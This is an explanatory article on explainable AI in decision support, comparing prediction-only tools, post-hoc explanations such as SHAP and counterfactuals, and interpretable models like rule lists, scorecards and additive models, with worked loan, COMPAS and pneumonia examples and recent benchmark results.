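# Explained predictions, unexplained predictions and simple models in decision support: what explanation adds and what it costs

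## What an explained prediction is and how it could improve a decision

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a prediction and leaves the decision to them. Banks use these tools to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate whether a patient has a disease, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Most of these tools use a model, a mathematical rule that turns facts about a case (the inputs) into a prediction (the output). Developers fit the model to records of past cases by machine learning. Some tools show only the prediction, while others add an explanation of how the model arrived at it. The research field that produces these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Some models are simple enough that a person can read the whole calculation.

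Knowing the reasons behind a prediction helps a loan officer or a doctor use it better only under certain conditions, which can be stated fairly exactly. This benefit is the usual argument for explanation.

### One loan, three tools

A hypothetical applicant asks her bank for a $15,000 loan. She made two late payments in the past year, has held her job for fourteen months, earns a decent salary and owes other lenders 30% of her annual income.

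With a prediction-only tool, the loan officer's screen shows a 23% risk of default, the word "decline" and no reasons.

An explained prediction comes with an account of the predicted number. Here, the average applicant's risk is 12%; the late payments add 8 percentage points, the short time in the job adds 5, the debts add 3, and the salary subtracts 5. The model is a complex model, meaning one too large or intricate for a person to follow, such as a neural network or hundreds of combined decision trees. The officer therefore reads a list produced by a separate procedure that runs after training, rather than the model itself. This makes the list a post-hoc explanation. It is also a feature attribution, because it gives each input a number for its share in the prediction. Another kind of post-hoc explanation, the counterfactual explanation, states what would have to differ in the input for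 the output to change ("with one late payment instead of two, approve"). A written rationale, also post-hoc, gives reasons in ordinary language, and usually a language model generates it.

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow. Here it might be a scorecard that gives 3 points for two or more late payments in a year, 2 points for less than two years in the present job, and 2 points for debts above 40% of annual income. The bank declines anyone with 5 points or more, and this applicant has 5.

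Suppose the officer learns that one of the late payments was the bank's mistake. With the card, the officer crosses out the 3 points, gets 2, and approves the loan. The feature attribution shows that late payments weighed heavily, but the officer cannot tell from the 8 points what the model would compute for someone with one late payment, and so has to correct the record and rerun the tool. The officer with the prediction-only tool may not realise that the mistake matters.

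Real interpretable models can be as short as this card. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that predicts whether a person will be rearrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A learning algorithm found these rules in data, although they look simple enough for a person to have written. Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for using such models wherever the stakes are high, gives no single definition of "interpretable" because what counts depends on the field. Interpretable models range from those a reader can understand in full to those that only obey a sensible constraint, such as never lowering the predicted risk when debts go up. She also distinguishes two kinds of black box, a function too complicated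 for anyone to understand and a function that its owner keeps secret. A simple points card would be the second kind if the company that owned it did not let outsiders see it.

People use the phrase "traditional AI" in two senses. Some mean any tool that returns a prediction without reasons, which can include a huge neural network. Others mean older and simpler methods, such as scorecards, small decision trees and logistic regression (a formula that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability), many of which are easy to read. The phrase can therefore refer to the least readable model available or the most readable one. The first sense concerns what the user sees and the second concerns what the model is, so the same tool can fit both. For example, a bank can run the points card but show the officer only the word "decline". The officer then has a prediction-only tool, even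 though anyone at head office can read the model.

### From MYCIN to explainable AI

People wanted programs to explain their reasoning before the models that made this need pressing existed. In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a prototype expert system for diagnosing bacterial infections of the blood. An expert system is a program whose knowledge consists mainly of hand-written if-then rules. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes three component programs: one ran the consultation with the physician and produced diagnoses and therapy recommendations, one explained and justified the system's actions, and one let experts update the rules. During a consultation, a physician could type WHY to see the reasoning behind a step, and type it again to move further up the chain toward the overall goal. The explanation consisted of the rules the program had actually applied,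 so there was no doubt that it was true of the model.

An explanation made of such rules could still be incomplete. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that each rule condenses a deeper model of disease, and that only this model can support the rule. For example, a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children leaves out the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. A doctor who sees only the rule cannot tell when an exception would be safe. Buchanan's *Research on Expert Systems*, a Stanford survey of the field, lists both explanation and validation as directions for future work.

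Developers then stopped writing rules and fitted statistical models to data instead. For tasks such as recognising images, large models were far more accurate than any hand-written rules, but they no longer provided a readable chain of rules. A neural network computes its output through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and a doctor could not understand the output by reading those calculations.

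The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) drew up a programme on this problem in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, which did much to establish explainable AI as a named field. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, gave its aim as systems whose models and decisions end users can understand and "appropriately trust". Trust should be appropriate because a tool that is sometimes wrong does not deserve trust in every case. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides on the programme's progress, listed six questions a user might ask. Two are about the reasons for an output (why this, and why not something else), three are about reliability (when the system succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it), and the last is about how to correct an error. A feature attribution answers why the model gave this output,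 but it does not necessarily show when the tool fails.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Rudin points out that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, which is different from how the world works. MYCIN's bare rules already showed this difference, and readers of explanations still miss it.

If the attribution of 8 percentage points to late payments is accurate, her late payments raised the model's prediction. This doesn't show that paying late causes people to default, since illness or a lost job may cause both. Similarly, if people who apply after midnight default more often and the model has learned this pattern, an accurate explanation will list the hour of the application. An applicant who comes back at noon will then get a better score with the same finances. An accurate explanation can also omit a real cause of default, such as an illness, because the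 bank has no record of it. Interpretable models have the same limitations. The points card shows precisely how the score is calculated, but it contains no evidence on whether keeping a job for two years makes people more likely to repay.

An explanation can draw the officer's attention to an input, but the officer has to judge from their own knowledge of the world whether that input is misleading in a particular case. Short time in a job may be associated with default because many people change jobs after a dismissal. If this applicant left her last employer for a promotion, the usual link probably does not hold for her, and an officer who sees "short time in the job: +5" has a reason to discount it.

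### What people want explanations for

Most discussion of decision support focuses on using explanations to catch wrong predictions. An explanation might reveal that the model relied on a false record or on an input that means something unusual for this person. It might also reveal what the model left out. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict rearrest, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider alongside the score. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. They could easily see the omission if the model were readable.

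A second purpose is to give the user information they lack. If the late payments were to another lender whose records the officer cannot see, the officer learns of them from the explanation. Another purpose is to teach. An officer who reads hundreds of explained predictions might come to judge applications better, even when the tool is unavailable.

Developers want explanations that help them find faults in the model before anyone uses it. They are much less interested in a single explanation than in a pattern across thousands, such as the hour of application appearing repeatedly. The applicant wants reasons for the refusal so that she can dispute a false record, change something before applying again, or simply know why she was refused.

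One display often has to serve all these readers, but evidence that it works for one purpose does not show that it works for another. A feature attribution that does not make loan officers better at their work may still let a developer find the midnight fault within an afternoon. Judging whether an explanation teaches people requires testing them later without the tool. A bank that wants to know whether its officers catch wrong advice has to look at what they do when the advice is wrong.

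### When an explanation helps people catch wrong advice

For a choice between two options, such as approve or decline, the arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the tool's advice is right, *q* the rate at which users follow right advice, and *w* the rate at which they correct wrong advice. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice automatically means choosing correctly. The share of correct final decisions is then

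accuracy = *a*·*q* + (1 − *a*)·*w*

A user can make two kinds of error with the tool's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as following the advice when it is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is right. In the formula, over-reliance happens at the rate 1 − *w* and under-reliance at the rate 1 − *q*.

Suppose, for illustration, that without an explanation officers follow 90% of right advice and correct 40% of wrong advice. A merely persuasive explanation makes all advice seem better founded, so officers follow more of both the right and the wrong advice. An explanation that works as intended helps officers identify the wrong advice.

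| Tool right (*a*) | Explanation | Right advice followed (*q*) | Wrong advice corrected (*w*) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | none | 90% | 40% | 82.5% |
| 85% | only persuades | 95% | 25% | 84.5% |
| 85% | helps spot errors | 90% | 60% | 85.5% |
| 60% | none | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| 60% | only persuades | 95% | 25% | 67% |
| 60% | helps spot errors | 90% | 60% | 78% |

With the better tool, the persuasive explanation raises officers' accuracy by two percentage points. Out of 10,000 applications, they get 425 more decisions right by following good advice and 225 more wrong by following bad advice. With the weaker tool, the same change in behaviour leads to 300 more right decisions and 600 more wrong ones. In this example, the gains and losses are equal when the tool is right 75% of the time. A trial with the better tool would show that explanation improves decisions, but a bank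 that relied on that result and added the same kind of explanation to a weak tool would make its officers' decisions worse.

The tool alone is right 85% of the time, so the officers in the first rows, with or without the persuasive explanation, would do better by following every recommendation. People improve on the tool only if they correct more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − *a*)·*w* exceeds *a*·(1 − *q*). At 85% accuracy, officers who reject 10% of the right advice must catch about 57% of the wrong advice to match the tool's accuracy.

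Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same relation in other symbols, as correct adherence plus correct overrides, and extend it to a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong and follows both at the same rate *f*. Then *q* equals *f*, *w* equals 1 − *f*, and the expected accuracy is (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)·*f*. If the tool is right more than half the time, accuracy rises steadily with *f*. At *a* = 0.85, the user scores 74.5% by following 85% of the advice and 81.5% by following 95% of it, though the user is no better at telling right advice from wrong. The maximum is 85%, which the user reaches by following all the advice and therefore adding nothing to the tool's own accuracy.

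Accuracy alone can therefore hide how an explanation changed users' decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a tool is right 70% of the time. Users who blindly follow half its advice get half their decisions right. With one explanation, they follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right. With another, they follow 90%, and all the advice they reject is right. Both groups get 60% of their decisions right, but the first has learned to recognise good advice, though it still rejects much of it, while the second follows more advice and has become worse at choosing which to reject.

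Measuring how often people follow the tool does not solve the problem either, because the same rate of following can produce very different results. Users who follow 70% of the advice from that 70% tool can be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, depending on which advice they follow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore splits the shortfall in people's decisions into a part due to following the tool too often or too rarely and a part due to failing to tell cases apart. A cruder remedy is to report *q* and *w* separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends after an experiment in which explanations raised people's confidence without changing their accuracy.

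The formula makes three simplifications that matter for a real bank. It holds *q* and *w* fixed as the quality of the tool changes, although people may well become warier of a tool that keeps failing. It counts all errors equally, although a default costs a lender much more than turning away a good customer. It also assumes that someone eventually learns which advice was right, but a bank never finds out whether the people it declined would have repaid, so it can estimate these rates only from cases with a known outcome.

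### How much an explanation could be worth

The discussion so far describes what happens once people have seen an explanation. It would be useful to know beforehand whether an explanation could help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats an explanation as information and values it by how much it could improve decisions.

Their first result is that a post-hoc explanation contains no information about the outcome beyond what is already in the inputs and the prediction, because the procedure computes it from those two. Neither the explanation nor the prediction would help an ideal reasoner who has the complete file, including the model's inputs, and knows exactly how often borrowers with each combination of facts default. The proof uses a theorem from the 1950s by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal never makes it more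 useful for a decision.

No loan officer is such a reasoner, and the result shows that an explanation can help only if the person lacks some of the model's inputs or has them but doesn't make full use of them. In the first case, the explanation can provide new information. In the second, it can help the person use information they already have. For example, an officer with twenty files to read may overlook late payments until the attribution points to them. Guo and colleagues describe another route, in which a person who weighs evidence erratically compares the inputs highlighted by the explanation with their own sense of what matters, to judge whether the prediction is likely to be right. Both routes depend on prior knowledge. A trainee who doesn't know how finances relate to default, or how good the tool is, has nothing to check the explanation against. Only a direct statement about the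 outcome would help that person, such as the probability that the advice is correct.

Guo and colleagues build three measures from this. R(X) is the best average result that anyone could achieve with all the facts of each case, and R(∅) is the best result from a fixed policy that ignores them, such as approving everybody. The first measure, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that any explanation could improve on that policy. If it is small, explanations are not worth pursuing for that task. The second measure replaces R(∅) with R(H), the best result obtainable from knowing only what people decide without the explanation. R(X) − R(H) is the part of the value that human judgment has not yet captured. The third is the observed change in results when people receive the explanation, and it can be negative.

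Guo and colleagues applied these measures to the decision whether to perform an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and leaving the patient alone scores 0.5. On hospital records with chest X-rays, ideal use of the facts raised the average score by about 0.12 over the best fixed policy, an improvement of roughly a quarter, so there was room for explanations to help. But each of the four kinds of explanation tested could by itself provide far less than 0.12, although showing a similar earlier case did better than feature attribution. The explanations alone also added very little to the decisions implied by the radiologists' reports. Nearly all the value was still in the images and records, so an explanation would have to help doctors read those better.

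The same analysis helps make sense of two earlier experiments. In one, explanations helped people detect fake hotel reviews, a task they did poorly unaided. In the other, explanations barely helped people judge whether product reviews were favourable, and contained almost nothing that people's own judgments had missed. This interpretation is made in hindsight and should be treated with caution, because highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 percentage points compared with 10 for the genuine highlights, even though random words reveal nothing about how the model works.

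Guo and colleagues also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations aid decisions only when they let the user verify the advice. Their counterexample is a plain warning that the tool is unreliable. The warning does not help an officer verify any particular prediction, but it can lead the officer to rely instead on what the applicant said in the interview, which the model did not have.

The framework needs a decision with a true answer that the decision-maker does not know at the time. Loan officers, doctors and developers looking for faults all make such decisions. The framework fits much less well when a loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, since she may want to know even if the answer would not change any decision of hers. For loan officers, it suggests an easy precaution: the bank can first have a sample of officers decide without explanations, find out which facts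 in the file they fail to use, and then choose an explanation that bears on those facts.

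## Trying a simple model first

A bank that wants a risk model for its loan officers can find out early whether it needs a complex one by fitting an interpretable model and a complex model to the same records and comparing their predictions. If the interpretable model does about as well, the officers can read the calculation itself, and nobody has to produce a post-hoc explanation or check that it is true. Researchers disagree about how often interpretable models do about as well, partly because they try different simple models.

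### How a readable model produces a prediction

Rudin's main example is a rule list for predicting rearrest. The reader checks three rules in order: the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The reader predicts arrest as soon as one rule fits, and no arrest if none does.

A 22-year-old woman with three prior offences does not fit the first rule but fits the second, so the model predicts an arrest. It predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old with three prior offences, but one more offence would reverse that prediction.

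*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, the algorithm that found this list. It minimises the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With the paper's rearrest penalty of 0.005 and about 6,200 people in the training data, an extra rule had to correct at least 31 more errors than it introduced. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS calculates the best result that any completion of an unfinished list could reach, and drops the unfinished list if a finished one already does better. The list that remains is provably the best of its kind on the training data. Older methods add rules one at a time and give no such proof, so when they produce a poor list, nobody can tell whether rule lists suit the problem badly or the search missed a better one.

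The bank's card in the loan example is a points score. Experts have written such scores by hand since at least 1928, but an algorithm can also choose the points. One algorithm, RiskSLIM, searches for the whole-number points from −10 to 10 that best fit past cases, with a penalty for each input it uses. Rudin reports that a common shortcut, rounding the weights of a logistic regression, tends to give less accurate scores. One of her collaborators, designing a medical score, spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before the algorithm helped him.

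A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces the points with curves, one for each input:

log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Each f is a curve the reader can see on a graph, and β₀ is a baseline. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of inputs, which the reader can view as heat maps. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fits a model of this kind to the risk of dying from pneumonia. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If the other terms contribute nothing, the total is −0.85, a risk of 30%. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, the age term is −0.27 instead, and the risk is 19%.

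### Making the comparison

The bank tests both models on cases that it did not use to fit them, preferably from a later period. Caruana and colleagues, for example, fitted their hospital readmission model to patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on patients from 2013. The bank should also tune both models with equal care. Rudin complains that researchers often put more effort into tuning their own method than the rival methods, which makes the differences between methods look larger than they are.

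A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks applicants, so a model can have a high AUC and still understate everybody's risk. The bank therefore also has to check calibration. If the model is well calibrated, about 20% of the applicants with a predicted risk of 20% will default.

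Suppose the bank tests both models on 10,000 past loans. They give the same advice on 9,600. On the other 400, the complex model is right 220 times and the simple model 180 times. The complex model is therefore right 40 more times, but the 95% interval for that gain runs from about 1 to 79. The value of the gain depends on the kind of error it removes. Preventing 40 defaults on $15,000 loans could save up to $600,000, while approving 40 more good customers would earn only the profit on their loans.

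The officers' corrections can also make up for a small gap in accuracy. At the rates in the earlier example (90% of right advice followed, 40% of wrong advice corrected), a tool that is right 86% of the time leads to 83% correct decisions. A readable tool that is right 85% of the time leads to the same result if officers correct a little over 43% of its errors instead of 40%. They may not do so just because the tool is readable, so the bank has to measure this too.

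### Rudin's argument and the COMPAS comparison

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explanations of complex ones, partly because a post-hoc explanation that matched a complex model everywhere could replace it. Her argument also depends on how accurate simple models are. In her experience, they usually perform about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income and analysts have prepared the data properly. Many people believe that a readable model must predict worse, and DARPA illustrated this trade-off with a chart in the announcement of its explainable AI programme, but Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and its axes had no units.

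She also thinks readability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in its data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, and the team's most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful inputs. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which predicted as well as the complex models and won a prize.

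Rudin chose these cases from her own career. She writes that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but she allows that one could exist.

The evidence is firmer for the comparison with COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. They split the records into ten parts and tested each part with a list fitted to the other nine. The lists were right in 66.5% of cases on average, and COMPAS was right in 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. Sampling error alone makes the 66.5% uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points either way, so the half-point difference doesn't show that either is more accurate. The lists differed slightly from the one above. Their second rule typically covered ages 21 to 22, and some had an extra rule for ages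 23 to 25.

Neither method predicts rearrest well, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. Both also wrongly predicted rearrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this may be because the black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records. They argue that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can read the model, but they do not claim that their lists are fair.

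The COMPAS result is limited evidence on the trade-off, because COMPAS may itself be fairly simple. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The result does show that a free, public model can match an expensive secret one. The same paper gives more direct evidence on the trade-off, since the rule lists were as accurate on these data as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

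Rudin adds a practical objection to COMPAS, which is that staff can make mistakes entering its more than 130 inputs. If each input has an independent 1% chance of error, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three inputs, the figure would be 3%. This is an objection to long questionnaires rather than to complex models, which may need only a few inputs and can take them from electronic records. A single mistake may also do more damage in a short list, where entering four prior offences instead of three can reverse the prediction. Angelino and colleagues mention that officials miscalculated even a nine-factor public risk score in serious criminal cases, which led to a lawsuit.

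Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black-box models where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate their interpretable alternatives were. She admits that interpretable models take more work and expertise to build, and that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if their model consisted of three public rules.

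### Why a simple model might be among the good ones

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the possible models whose accuracy is close to the best, say within one percentage point. Many models can fit a limited set of records about equally well, so the Rashomon set may be large and its members may work in very different ways. If it is large and varied enough, some of its members are probably close to a simpler model, which is then accurate too.

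Her evidence is that neural networks, random forests and other methods often score about the same on the same data, although their formulas have little in common. This makes the argument plausible but does not prove it. All the accurate models for a problem could need hundreds of terms, and even if a short one exists, it can be very hard to compute. The argument is also more convincing for small or noisy datasets than for very large ones, where a small real advantage for the complex model will be clear.

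If many models are equally accurate, a small change in the data can make an algorithm produce a different one. Rudin welcomes this because experts can then choose the model that makes most sense to them, though she acknowledges that other researchers disagree. An applicant might also disagree, because two equally accurate models can produce different results for her.

### The pneumonia model

A model can do well on held-out cases and still be dangerous to use. The best-known example began in the mid-1990s, when researchers on a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

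The project also tried a method that learns readable rules, and one of the rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A tool that followed the pattern would have recommended treating them as outpatients, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

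The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It also had a weight that lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, but the researchers could see and change it.

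Caruana and colleagues returned to one of these datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They compared five methods on it and on the much larger set of hospital readmissions:

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs of inputs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
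| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The additive models did as well as the complex ones on both tasks. The pneumonia differences are small for a test on 4,352 patients, of whom about 470 would have died if the overall death rate applied, so the order of the closest models could change with another sample. The readmission column shows that the choice of simple model can affect the conclusion. Someone who had tried only logistic regression would have found a gap of 0.03 and concluded that readable models predict less well.

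The additive model with pairs showed the asthma effect again, on a graph that anyone could check. Doctors could delete that term or redraw its graph so that asthma raised the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers in the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again earlier and more intensive care. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, explains that the old neural network probably contained the chest-pain pattern too, but nobody looked for it because the rule learner had produced no rule about it.

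The heart-rate curve showed that the records contained no rates between 40 and 120, because the database used 0 for every rate that was normal or unmeasured. This was the case for 91% of patients.

A test on held-out patients could not have revealed the asthma problem, because those patients had received the same care. Caruana (2022) notes in slides for a talk that such patterns improve a model's score on the test set, so repairing the model may well lower its measured accuracy. He adds that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without it. The graphs show correlations, which are not enough to decide which patterns to remove. A doctor has to explain why the asthma patients survived.

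### How large the gap is now

The complex models available for comparison have changed since these studies. For years, boosted trees were usually the strongest method for tables in which each row is a case and each column an input. They now compete with tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. The bank gives such a network its past loans along with the new applications, and the network returns predictions without further training.

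Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, and the best boosted-tree method, CatBoost, had 0.750. In further experiments they varied the number of loans and the share that defaulted:

| Data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
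|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of loans default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of loans default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

With only 750 loans, logistic regression did almost as well as CatBoost. On the large datasets in the second row, it was 0.054 behind CatBoost and 0.067 behind TabPFN-3. Baesens and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.01 as too small to matter in practice. Across all 14 datasets, they estimate an 87% probability that TabPFN-3 beats logistic regression by more than 0.01. The probability that TabPFN-3 beats CatBoost by more than 0.01 is only 57%, with a 43% probability of no practical difference.

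The simple model was better calibrated overall. On average, logistic regression's predicted default rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the real one. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 points on average, and CatBoost predicted too many, by an average of 1.27 points. A bank that only needs to rank applicants can ignore these errors, and one that needs accurate default rates can often correct them with a separate adjustment. These averages do not show whether a model is well calibrated for high-risk and low-risk applicants separately.

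Baesens and colleagues did not test an additive model, so their results do not show how much accuracy a bank would lose by using one. Studies of other tabular data suggest that the loss is often small. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model with smooth curves and interaction terms that ranked in the top third on a large benchmark, against 29 other methods for predicting quantities and 32 for predicting categories. They also report that the additive structure helped when the test data differed systematically from the training data, which would matter to a bank whose applicants change with the economy. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the explainable boosting machine, a descendant of Caruana's method, ranked above the boosted-tree program XGBoost on a set of quantity-prediction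 problems, though some gap to the complex models remained.

No single simple method is the clear choice for predicting whether a loan will default, so the bank should try several. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. For predicting categories, such as default or no default, the best method varied from one dataset to the next, and the usual measures of a dataset's complexity did not help predict which method would do best.

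Foundation models also lead boosted trees outside credit, though not everywhere. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets and XGBoost 0.828, a difference of 0.026 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.047). *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, but that estimate comes from the developers of a software library for such models. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on small medical datasets about diabetes and heart disease, but XGBoost led on two collections of hospital records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759).

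The evidence supports Rudin's claim better for additive models than for logistic regression. A good additive model often performs nearly as well as boosted trees on tables with meaningful inputs, and the newest foundation models typically score one to four points higher on various measures. Some researchers are also trying to make foundation models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one, GAMformer, that produces the curves of an additive model directly from a table.

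### Where simple models stop being simple

All these comparisons use data in tables. A short list of rules about individual pixels in an X-ray, or individual points in a sound recording, would be useless because each means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks are far more accurate on such data, and she proposes making part of the network readable. In one design, the network recognises a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head and throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, though harder to train. The viewer can see which parts the network matched, but nobody can read how it computes their similarity.

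Length is another problem. Caruana's pneumonia model has 56 terms, and a doctor could look through all of them. The readmission model has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the terms for each patient by how much they add to the risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the two largest terms were total hospital stays (40) and stays in the past year (19). Rudin similarly suggests that if a bank refuses a loan when any one of several hundred conditions holds, it needs to show the applicant only one condition that she met. These methods give a short, true account of one case, but they wouldn't have helped someone who read only the first hundred graphs find the asthma fault if it had been on the three-thousandth.

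A short formula can also be hard to understand because its inputs are complex. When a loan dataset had more than 99 inputs, Baesens and colleagues condensed them into at most 99 principal components, each a weighted mixture of the original inputs. One of their datasets had 2,986 inputs. A logistic regression on the components is still a weighted sum, but a loan officer could not say what a high value on the seventh component means.

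A simple model can also do as well as a more complex one on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture or a text. On the longest embeddings in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), logistic regression was right 87.2% of the time and TabPFN 85.8%, although logistic regression was less well calibrated. The logistic regression is as simple as any model in this section, but the complex part of the calculation happens earlier, inside the network. To keep the whole calculation readable, analysts have to build inputs that people in the field recognise, such as debts as a share of income, and that takes time and knowledge of lending.

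## Producing an explanation for a complex model

If the complex model predicts clearly better, the bank may decide to use it and give its loan officers post-hoc explanations. Developers can choose among several well-known methods. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) matches the common types to questions a user might ask. A feature attribution answers "why?", a counterfactual explanation answers "how could I get a different result?", and similar past cases answer "what else is like this?" Two methods can therefore give different accounts of one prediction without either being mistaken.

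An invented model with two yes/no inputs shows how this happens. The bank refuses any loan with a predicted default risk of 20% or more.

| Applicant | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% | approve |
| Missed payment only | 15% | approve |
| High debt only | 10% | approve |
| Missed payment and high debt | 40% | refuse |

The example model has only four numbers, which need no post-hoc explanation, but a real complex model has far too many combinations to list. In the example, a missed payment alone adds 10 percentage points to the risk and high debt alone adds 5, but the two together add 35. The extra 20 points come from the combination, and explanation methods differ mainly in how they treat them. The applicant in the examples below has both a missed payment and high debt.

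### Dividing the prediction among the inputs

The best-known feature attribution method, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs and the proceeds are its prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

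The calculation starts from another applicant, here the one with neither problem, and changes her inputs one at a time to match the real applicant's. If the missed payment comes first, the risk rises from 5% to 15%, and adding the debt then raises it to 40%, so the payment gets 10 points and the debt gets 25. In the other order, the debt gets 5 points and the payment gets 30. An input's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders, which is 20 points for the missed payment and 15 for the debt. These values and the starting risk of 5% add up to 40%.

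For any number of inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those inputs have the applicant's own values. The second bracket is therefore the amount input i adds to the output once the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and each possibility has a weight of one half.

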